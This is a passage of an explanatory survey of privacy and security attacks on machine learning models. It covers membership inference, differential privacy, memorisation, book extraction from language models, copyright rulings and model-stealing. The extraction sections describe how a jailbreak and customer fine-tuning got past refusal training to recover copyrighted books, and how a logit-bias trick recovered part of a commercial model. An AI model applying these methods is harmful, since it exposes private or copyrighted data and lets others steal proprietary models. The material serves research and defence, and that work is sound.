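They also trained a Google model on Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The records included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and causes of injury such as drug misuse. The attack's precision was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them. The model overfitted, with 66% accuracy on its training records and 51% on new ones. Carlini and colleagues consider both datasets too simple to support general conclusions.

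*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a simple threshold, without the extra work of training shadow models, came surprisingly close to the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues also use shadow models, but compare each record only with itself. Their likelihood-ratio attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
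2. He notes the probability p that each one gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. He calculates the mean and standard deviation for the "in" models and for the "out" models.
4. He queries the target, converts its probability in the same way, and calculates how likely that value is under each distribution.
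5. He divides the "in" likelihood by the "out" likelihood and flags the record if the ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the target model gives a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.97, which is a logit of 3.48. For an unusual patient, the "in" models (trained with the record) might average 4 and the "out" models (trained without it) 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 19, which is strong evidence of membership. For a textbook case, the "in" models might average 4 and the "out" models 3.8, with the same standard deviations. The ratio is then 0.92, so the same probability is almost no evidence either way.

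The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no test with the same false-positive rate can identify more members than one based on the true likelihood ratio. The attack only approximates that test, because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes that number is normally distributed.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, each of which took about six minutes to train, or roughly 26 hours if trained one after another. The attacker can reuse them for every record, as long as each record is in half of the training sets. The attacker can also train only "out" models in advance, and the attack then identifies at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard the likelihood-ratio attack as the best black-box method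 at very low false-positive rates.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attack tests a million candidate records and catches 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the records are members, it flags 25,000 members and 500 non-members, so 98% of the flagged records are members. If only one in a thousand is a member, there are far more non-members to flag by mistake. The attack then flags 50 members and 999 non-members, so only about 5% of the flagged records are members.

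The average accuracy of this attack, with half the candidates members, is only about 52%, because it misses 95% of the members. Yet it is far more dangerous than one that is right 52% of the time about everybody, since the attacker knows which of his guesses to trust. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. On that measure, the order of the attacks changes:

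| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

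The third attack produces confident predictions only for unusual images, so its average accuracy is the lowest of the four, even though it identifies more members than the first two.

The attack on Google's shopping model caught nearly every member with 94% precision on a test set split equally between members and non-members, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%. At that rate, if only one candidate in a thousand were a member, fewer than 2% of the records it flagged would be members.

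### Which records and models leak most

Unusual records are the easiest to detect, because a model that hasn't trained on them predicts their labels poorly. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Images of the same kinds of object from another dataset were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and deliberately mislabelled images were much easier. For the same reason, a patient with a rare combination of conditions may be at more risk than the dataset's average suggests.

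Overfitted models generally leak more, but the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to the risk. Carlini and colleagues found that one model could be 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap. More accurate models also tended to be more vulnerable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* proposes using the ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign instead, which a developer can monitor without running an attack.

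Keeping details of the model secret offers limited protection. Against one ready-made CIFAR-10 network, an attack using shadow models with the wrong architecture identified 4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 5% using the right architecture. White-box access did not improve the attack at low false-positive rates either. The information the service returns can matter more. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review nine studies in which attackers used explanations of a model's predictions to infer membership. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant how much more income she would need for approval, and the size of that increase can be a clue to whether her record was in the training data.

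### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome, so it applies only to training that involves randomness. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record removed. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

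and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here ε is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget in evasion attacks. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of models that would lead a certain attacker to flag the record as a member. If the record is in the training set, the probability that the model falls in S is his true-positive rate. If it isn't, that probability is his false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

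true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of members. If half of the candidates are members, at most about 73% of the records the attacker flags will be members. These limits hold even if the attacker sees the parameters, knows every other training record and has unlimited computing power.

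With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the limit is 298%, which rules out nothing. Swapping D and D′ and considering the models for which the attacker answers "non-member" gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how training updates the parameters. For each example in a batch, they calculate the gradient of the loss and shrink it if it exceeds a fixed size, a step called clipping. They then add random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. With a limit of 1, an unusual record whose gradient has size 50 can contribute only 1, and noise of similar size helps hide whether it contributed at all. Hundreds of thousands of records whose gradients point in the same direction still outweigh the noise. Every update reveals a little about the records, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss across all updates to get ε.

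An actual attack may succeed much less often than the formula allows. When Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with very little noise, the proven ε was too large to guarantee anything, yet their attack did no better than chance. Clipping gradients without adding any noise also weakened the attack considerably. This protection is useful, but it was tested against only one attack, and a stronger one could quickly change the result, as has happened with evasion defences.

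### The cost for a language model

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers combined about 518,000 sequences of text in each update so that the noise would be small compared with the total. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, so an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.74% of members.

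| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

The developers compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2.

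The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. If someone's text fills two sequences, applying the definition twice doubles ε to 4 and raises the limit from 0.74% to about 5.5%. With four sequences, ε is 8 and the limit disappears. The developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate.

General knowledge declines most in the table, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents. Limiting the influence of each sequence makes such facts hard to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it.

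They also found that such models write false statements about what they haven't learned instead of leaving it out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that were too new for its original training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automatic checker found support for 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after fine-tuning with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model therefore apparently gained nothing from fine-tuning at ε = 8. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these topics, though human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

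### Attacks on large language models

The likelihood-ratio attack needs many shadow models, and training even one large language model is very expensive. Most researchers have therefore used weaker attacks that need no shadow models, such as checking whether the target model assigns unusually high probability to a passage. Several papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for these attacks, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

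In many of those tests, the members dated from before the model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it, so the two groups differed by date as well as by membership. If the cutoff was the end of 2023, a program that flagged every article without the words "2024" or "2025" as a member could score well without querying the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) summarises this criticism and cites *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among the papers showing that the attacks often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source.

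To test whether weak attacks explained the earlier results, Hayes and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack at a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text that they split at random so that dates couldn't reveal membership. Each attack used 128 shadow models.

The attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When the models saw each passage once, with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise steadily with model size. The model with 85 million parameters was the most vulnerable, while the AUC for the one with 1 billion was 0.553. Repetition made a larger difference. Training a model with 140 million parameters on the same data ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

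Passages that a model saw late in training were easier to detect, and long passages often were too. For many passages, though, the attack's result changed with the random order of the training data. The model was also no more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if the attack could identify it.

These results don't directly measure the risk in today's largest models, which have far more than 1 billion parameters. An attacker is also unlikely to be able to train 128 copies of one. Attacks may work better against a model that a company has fine-tuned on a small set of private documents, especially if the company made several training passes over them.

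### Membership inference as evidence

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book might run a membership inference attack and offer the result as proof. To judge the result, a court would need to know how often the attack would flag her book if the developer had not used it. She could measure this directly only with a comparable model trained without the book, which she is unlikely to have. Testing the attack on novels published after the training cutoff is a poor substitute because those novels also differ from hers in date. Reviews and quotations elsewhere on the web could also make her sentences more predictable to a model that never trained on the book itself.

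Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and two colleagues titled a 2024 paper *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues show how weak the evidence from a single passage can be. In a test where half of all candidates were members of the training data, 287 of the 1,000 passages that their attack rated most likely to be members were not. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, then at the same true and false positive rates, only about 2% of the passages the attack flagged would have been members.

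Weak evidence from each of a book's many passages could add up, but so would any difference in date or style between the book and the texts used for comparison.

An author can solve the comparison problem by preparing before she publishes. She generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random to include in her text, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she measures the model's loss on all of them. If the model never trained on her text, the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, so that result would be strong evidence of training. The test works only if the service reveals probabilities and the model trained on the string often enough to learn it. It can't show whether the developer took the text from her website or from someone else's copy, and it can't be used for books already in print.

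## Recovering training data from a model

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has, while other attacks recover information the attacker lacks. Researchers use overlapping names for these other attacks. Oksuz and colleagues, for example, treat inferring a single hidden attribute as partial model inversion. It is clearer to classify the attacks by what the attacker obtains.

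| Attack | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | A training record, word for word, in the model's output | A language model completes a customer's private email from its first line |
| Reconstruction from parameters | A training record, calculated from the model's numbers | An observer works out what a message contained from how it changed the spam filter |
| Model inversion | A typical member of a class | An attacker obtains a blurred portrait of "employee 17" from a face recogniser |
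| Attribute inference | A hidden detail about one person | A patient's age and recommended dose point to a genetic trait |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole dataset | A hospital's model reveals what share of its patients had hepatitis |

Changes in the spam filter's parameters can reveal the data used to train it. Suppose that, as in federated learning, a customer's server trains the filter on one message and sends back the new parameters. The message is a wanted newsletter from an unknown sender with three links, and the filter wrongly gave it a spam probability of 0.931. One training step lowers the link parameter by an amount proportional to 0.931 × 3, and lowers the unknown-sender parameter and the constant each by an amount proportional to 0.931. Anyone who sees the parameters before and after the step can divide the change in the link parameter by the change in the constant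 to get 3, the number of links. If the step averages over many messages, the same division gives only a mixture of their link counts.

Property inference can be just as simple. If a spam filter ignored its input and learned only a constant of −1.1, it would give every message a spam probability of 0.25. An attacker could infer from the constant that a quarter of the training messages were spam.

### Does inversion reveal more than the general pattern?

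In model inversion, the attacker picks a class and adjusts an input to maximize the model's confidence in that class. For the spam filter, this produces a message from an unknown sender with as many links as the attacker allows. The result describes spam in general, which the attacker could have guessed, and matches no particular message.

If each class in a face recogniser contains one person, the typical member of a class is that person. Suppose the developer trained the model on 50 photographs of employee 17. Leaving out one photograph would hardly change the portrait that an attacker obtains, but with none of them the model would have no class for that employee. The portrait therefore reveals something about the employee that the general pattern of human faces would not, even if it matches none of the photographs.

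The same comparison works for attribute inference. If a model lets an attacker guess a genetic trait correctly for 80% of the patients in its training set and 78% of similar patients outside it, only two percentage points come from training on those patients, and the rest comes from patterns shared by both groups.

Some inversion attacks recover the data a person submitted to a model, even if the model never trained on it. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who obtain the explanation that a service gave someone else. A lender might tell a customer that her income raised her score by 0.4. If the lender's model adds 0.02 for every £1,000 above an average income of £50,000, she earns £70,000. An attacker can learn this rule by submitting records of his own, then apply it to her stolen explanation.

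### Defining and testing memorisation

A model has memorised a record to the extent that training on the record changed the model's output for it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines this for labels by comparing training with and without the record. As a formula, the memorisation of an example with input x and label y is

P(f(x) = y after training with the example) − P(f(x) = y after training without it),

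where the probability is over the randomness in training. If an image classifier recognises a certain photograph of a rare bird 95% of the time when it has trained on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the memorisation is 0.85. For an ordinary pigeon the figures might be 99% and 98%, a difference of 0.01. For language models, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes an equivalent measure that uses the change in loss.

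Retraining a large language model once for each record, with that record left out, would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore usually test for memorization by taking 100 tokens of known training text, prompting the model with the first 50 and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most likely next token, so the result is yes or no.

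*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the probability of a 50-token continuation is only about 0.5%. The paper counts a passage as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%, or one success per thousand attempts on average. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability was 35.2% with the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1 model, or about one success in three attempts.

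A model can also complete text it has never seen, if the text is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier method that searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a famous remark by an ice hockey player, and treated success as extraction. The method made Llama 2 produce that remark, but it also produced something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

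Their remedy is to run the same test on similar passages from outside the training data. With 999 of these controls and an accepted false-positive rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. They applied this method to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the passages that seemed to be extracted were probably just predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

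### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary for accuracy, and not merely a sign of careless training:

1. Real data have a long tail of rare cases, such as unusual breeds of dog.
2. A training set may contain only one example of a rare case.
3. Nothing else in the data shows the right label for that case, so the model can learn it only by fitting that example individually.
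4. Rare cases are common enough in total that a model which refuses to do this loses accuracy.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs of dogs, and each of 2,000 rare breeds makes up one in 10,000 of all dogs. About 37% of these breeds, or 736, will appear exactly once in the training set. Together they account for about 7.4% of new photographs, and a model that ignores single examples can only guess the breed in those photographs. The learning algorithm can't distinguish single examples that are mistakes from those of breeds that will appear again, so fitting them all works best, provided that mistakes are uncommon.

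Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this by estimating how individual training examples affect a network's answers. Networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorisation to harm under-represented groups more. This fits with the loss of general knowledge in language models trained with differential privacy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

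There are several objections to Feldman's argument. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) points out that many memorised examples don't help with any test example, and that a high memorisation score doesn't distinguish these from the useful ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether proofs of this kind apply to typical datasets. The argument also concerns labels. A classifier that has to memorise a particular dog's breed doesn't need to be able to reproduce the photograph, and a language model can learn a rare fact without being able to reproduce the paragraph that contained it.

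### Removing duplicates

Much verbatim memorisation has the opposite cause, repetition in the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. When models trained on such data wrote without a prompt, over 1% of their output was copied exactly from the training text. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

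*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) seems to contradict this, reporting a higher test loss after deduplication for models with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. But the test text came from C4 with its duplicates left in. Lee and colleagues had found that over 4% of the test text in standard datasets overlapped with the training text, which lowers the test loss of a model that has memorised it. The higher loss after deduplication may therefore partly reflect less memorisation rather than worse general ability.

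Deduplication also misses copies that differ slightly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorisation, but attributes some of what remains to such near-duplicates. A popular novel is hard to deduplicate fully because quotations from it remain in reviews, essays and fan sites even after a developer removes every extra copy of the book.

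### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated online and that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half the books at random and half by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

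They moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the real text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. They then worked out what share of the book's characters fell within continuations whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

| Model | Book | Share at 1% or more | Share at 50% or more |
|---|---|---:|---:|
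| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |

Most models had memorised almost nothing from most books. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and of *1984*. The researchers kept prompting the model with real text from the books, so these results don't show that it could reproduce a whole book unaided. In a separate test, however, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the opening words.

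As a check, they ran the test on books published after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the 0.1% threshold, which suggests that the threshold is conservative and the method undercounts.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later used a much lower threshold, set by the highest-scoring original passage in a newer book by the same author. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but most of this would never appear in practice. A passage just above the threshold has a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, reaching a 95% chance of producing it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of the book word for word. The 68.5% figure also depends on how well a single newer book represents text that the model has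 not seen.

### Books from commercial services

Commercial chatbots have refusal training and output filters, so results from open-weight models don't necessarily apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it repeatedly to continue. They counted only words that came in the right order within nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, and divided the total by the length of the book. For the first Harry Potter book, the results were:

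| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, while the other two complied with a direct request. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. Developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

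Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, studied customer fine-tuning of commercial models. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write passages of fiction from plot summaries, then tested them on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on one novelist's work reproduced an average of 48.5% of each book by other writers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced about 7%.

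The 48.5% figure includes every matching run of five words or more, over 100 attempts at each passage. About three-quarters of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of the average book, came from runs longer than 50. Liu and colleagues found much less overlap when they compared the models' output with unrelated books, so chance doesn't explain the whole result. But short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, as the Wikipedia experiment showed. The strongest cases don't depend on them, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

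Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on real novels brought back text the models had already memorised. Tests on Llama 3.1 405B support this. The base model reproduced a great deal of text, the version with chatbot training reproduced very little, and fine-tuning reversed most of that drop. Refusal training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

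### Developers' replies and court rulings

In 2023, before the book studies, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Ahmed and colleagues sent their findings to the four developers in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged them. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. In December the method still worked on some of the systems.

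Two European courts differed in November 2025 on whether a trained model can be a copy of the works in its training data. In London, the High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the court reasoned that an infringing copy must at some point have contained the work, and this model never had. In Munich, a regional court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* reports that the judges established memorisation by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the model's output. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, they treated the parameters themselves as a reproduction, even though these store only probabilities, and rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU exception for text and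 data mining. The Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

American judges have mostly considered training. Two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that it can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) notes that the Anthropic ruling covered training on lawfully acquired books. Neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their work. Llama 3.1 70B had hardly memorised *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Such large differences in memorisation between books make it harder for authors to sue as a group.

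According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), no American court had decided by the summer of 2026 whether a model is itself a copy of what it has memorised. If it is, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody prompts it for the text. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward, which would make the 12.3% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* more relevant than the 68.5%. Lemley has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in some of these disputes.

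The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court in November to focus on how the Gemini chatbot uses news articles in its answers. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

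## Model extraction: copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers of a target model f to build a copy f̂.

Researchers judge a copy by one of three standards:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the correct label, P(f̂(x) = y).
- Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, P(f̂(x) = f(x)).
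- Functional equivalence means that f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input.

Suppose the spam filter gets eight out of ten test messages right. A copy that gets all ten right has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity. A copy that repeats all the filter's answers, including its two mistakes, has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Even the second copy may not be functionally equivalent, since it could differ from the filter on messages outside the test.

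*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) associates accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance. A competitor who wants to sell her own filter needs accuracy and would rather not copy the original's mistakes. The fraudster needs fidelity because she is looking for those mistakes. Functional equivalence suits an attacker who must know the target's answer to an input in advance, perhaps because one failed attempt would expose her. *SNIFF* (2020) explains that accuracy is the easiest standard to meet because the attacker can ignore the target's mistakes.

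### Solving for the parameters

For a simple model, extraction is school algebra. A logistic model with two inputs computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and, like the spam filter, converts it to a probability p. An attacker who sees p can reverse the conversion, because the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal s. Three queries then give her everything:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What it reveals |
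|---|---:|---:|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

With d inputs there are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough if each one adds new information. The queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not work here because all three return 0.5, which shows only that b is 0 and that the two weights sum to 0.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues described this attack in the 2016 paper *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and demonstrated it on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. The competitor could copy the two-input spam filter with three queries. A message with no links from a known sender returns 0.047, adding one link raises that to 0.142, and a message with no links from an unknown sender returns 0.269. The log-odds are about −3, −1.8 and −1, so the intercept is −3, the weight per link is 1.2 and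 the weight for an unknown sender is 2.

### Finding the bends in a neural network

Many neural networks use units that return zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows straight lines whose slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off.

For example, a network with one input and one such unit might compute f(x) = 1 + 2·max(0, x − 3). An attacker who doesn't know the formula queries 0 and 1 and gets 1 both times, so the line there is flat. She then queries 5 and 6 and gets 5 and 7, so the line there has a slope of 2. The two lines meet at x = 3, where the unit switches on. She can check this by querying 3, because a second bend between 1 and 5 would normally make the answer differ from 1.

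When there are several inputs, the changes in slope for each input at a bend reveal the ratios between that unit's weights. If the slope for the first input changes by 4 and the slope for the second by −2, the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker finds the other units in the layer the same way, then uses what she has learned to work on the next layer.

An attacker can never learn the exact weights from queries alone, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every answer unchanged. At best, she can build a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer to every input. *SNIFF* tries to recover the missing information by causing faults in the hardware that runs the network.

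The attacker needs the network's numerical outputs to many decimal places, and small errors in one layer carry over into the next. Many language models use smooth units, which have no bends to find. Confirming success is also difficult. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copies that differed from the target by at most 2⁻⁴⁵, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, on all but one in a billion inputs, although the procedure for matching their weights to the target's had failed. A method that checks the copy on every input works only for small networks, because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

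An attacker can instead train a copy on the target's answers, which works for much larger models but is less exact. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes such an attack on an image model with several million parameters that its developer had trained on a billion images. The attackers cut their own model's error rate by 10% but did not reach perfect fidelity. They couldn't have done so even with ideal data, because training involves randomness, some of it in the graphics processor. The paper's direct method, which solves for a network's parameters, produced a copy that agreed with its target on every test sample.

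### One layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted part of several commercial language models. Their attack relies on the shape of the last layer. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers whose length is the model's width. The logits are z = Wh, where h is this list and W is the last layer's weight matrix.

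Suppose a model's width is 2 and its vocabulary has four tokens. One prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third gives (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first plus twice the second. The logits for every further prompt will also be a combination of the first two sets, so the attacker can conclude that the width is 2. For a real model, she collects more sets of logits than the likely width and counts how many are linearly independent, allowing for rounding.

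The commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's gave probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often. The attackers gave a token a large bias to push it into the top few, read its probability and subtracted the bias. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They recovered W only up to a linear transformation, since a different W with a matching change in h gives the same logits. The attack revealed nothing about the other layers, which perform most of a model's computation.

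OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the bias with the returned probabilities in this way, which blocked the most efficient version of the attack. The researchers also described slower versions that use the bias without seeing any probabilities.

### Distillation at scale

Companies that train on a rival's language model usually use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the written answers of a "teacher", rather than trying to recover the rival model's parameters. In a 2024 Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper, for example, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. The project is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents,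 which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but can transfer selected skills to a smaller one.

In 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, OpenAI accused the Chinese company of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Google made similar complaints that month.

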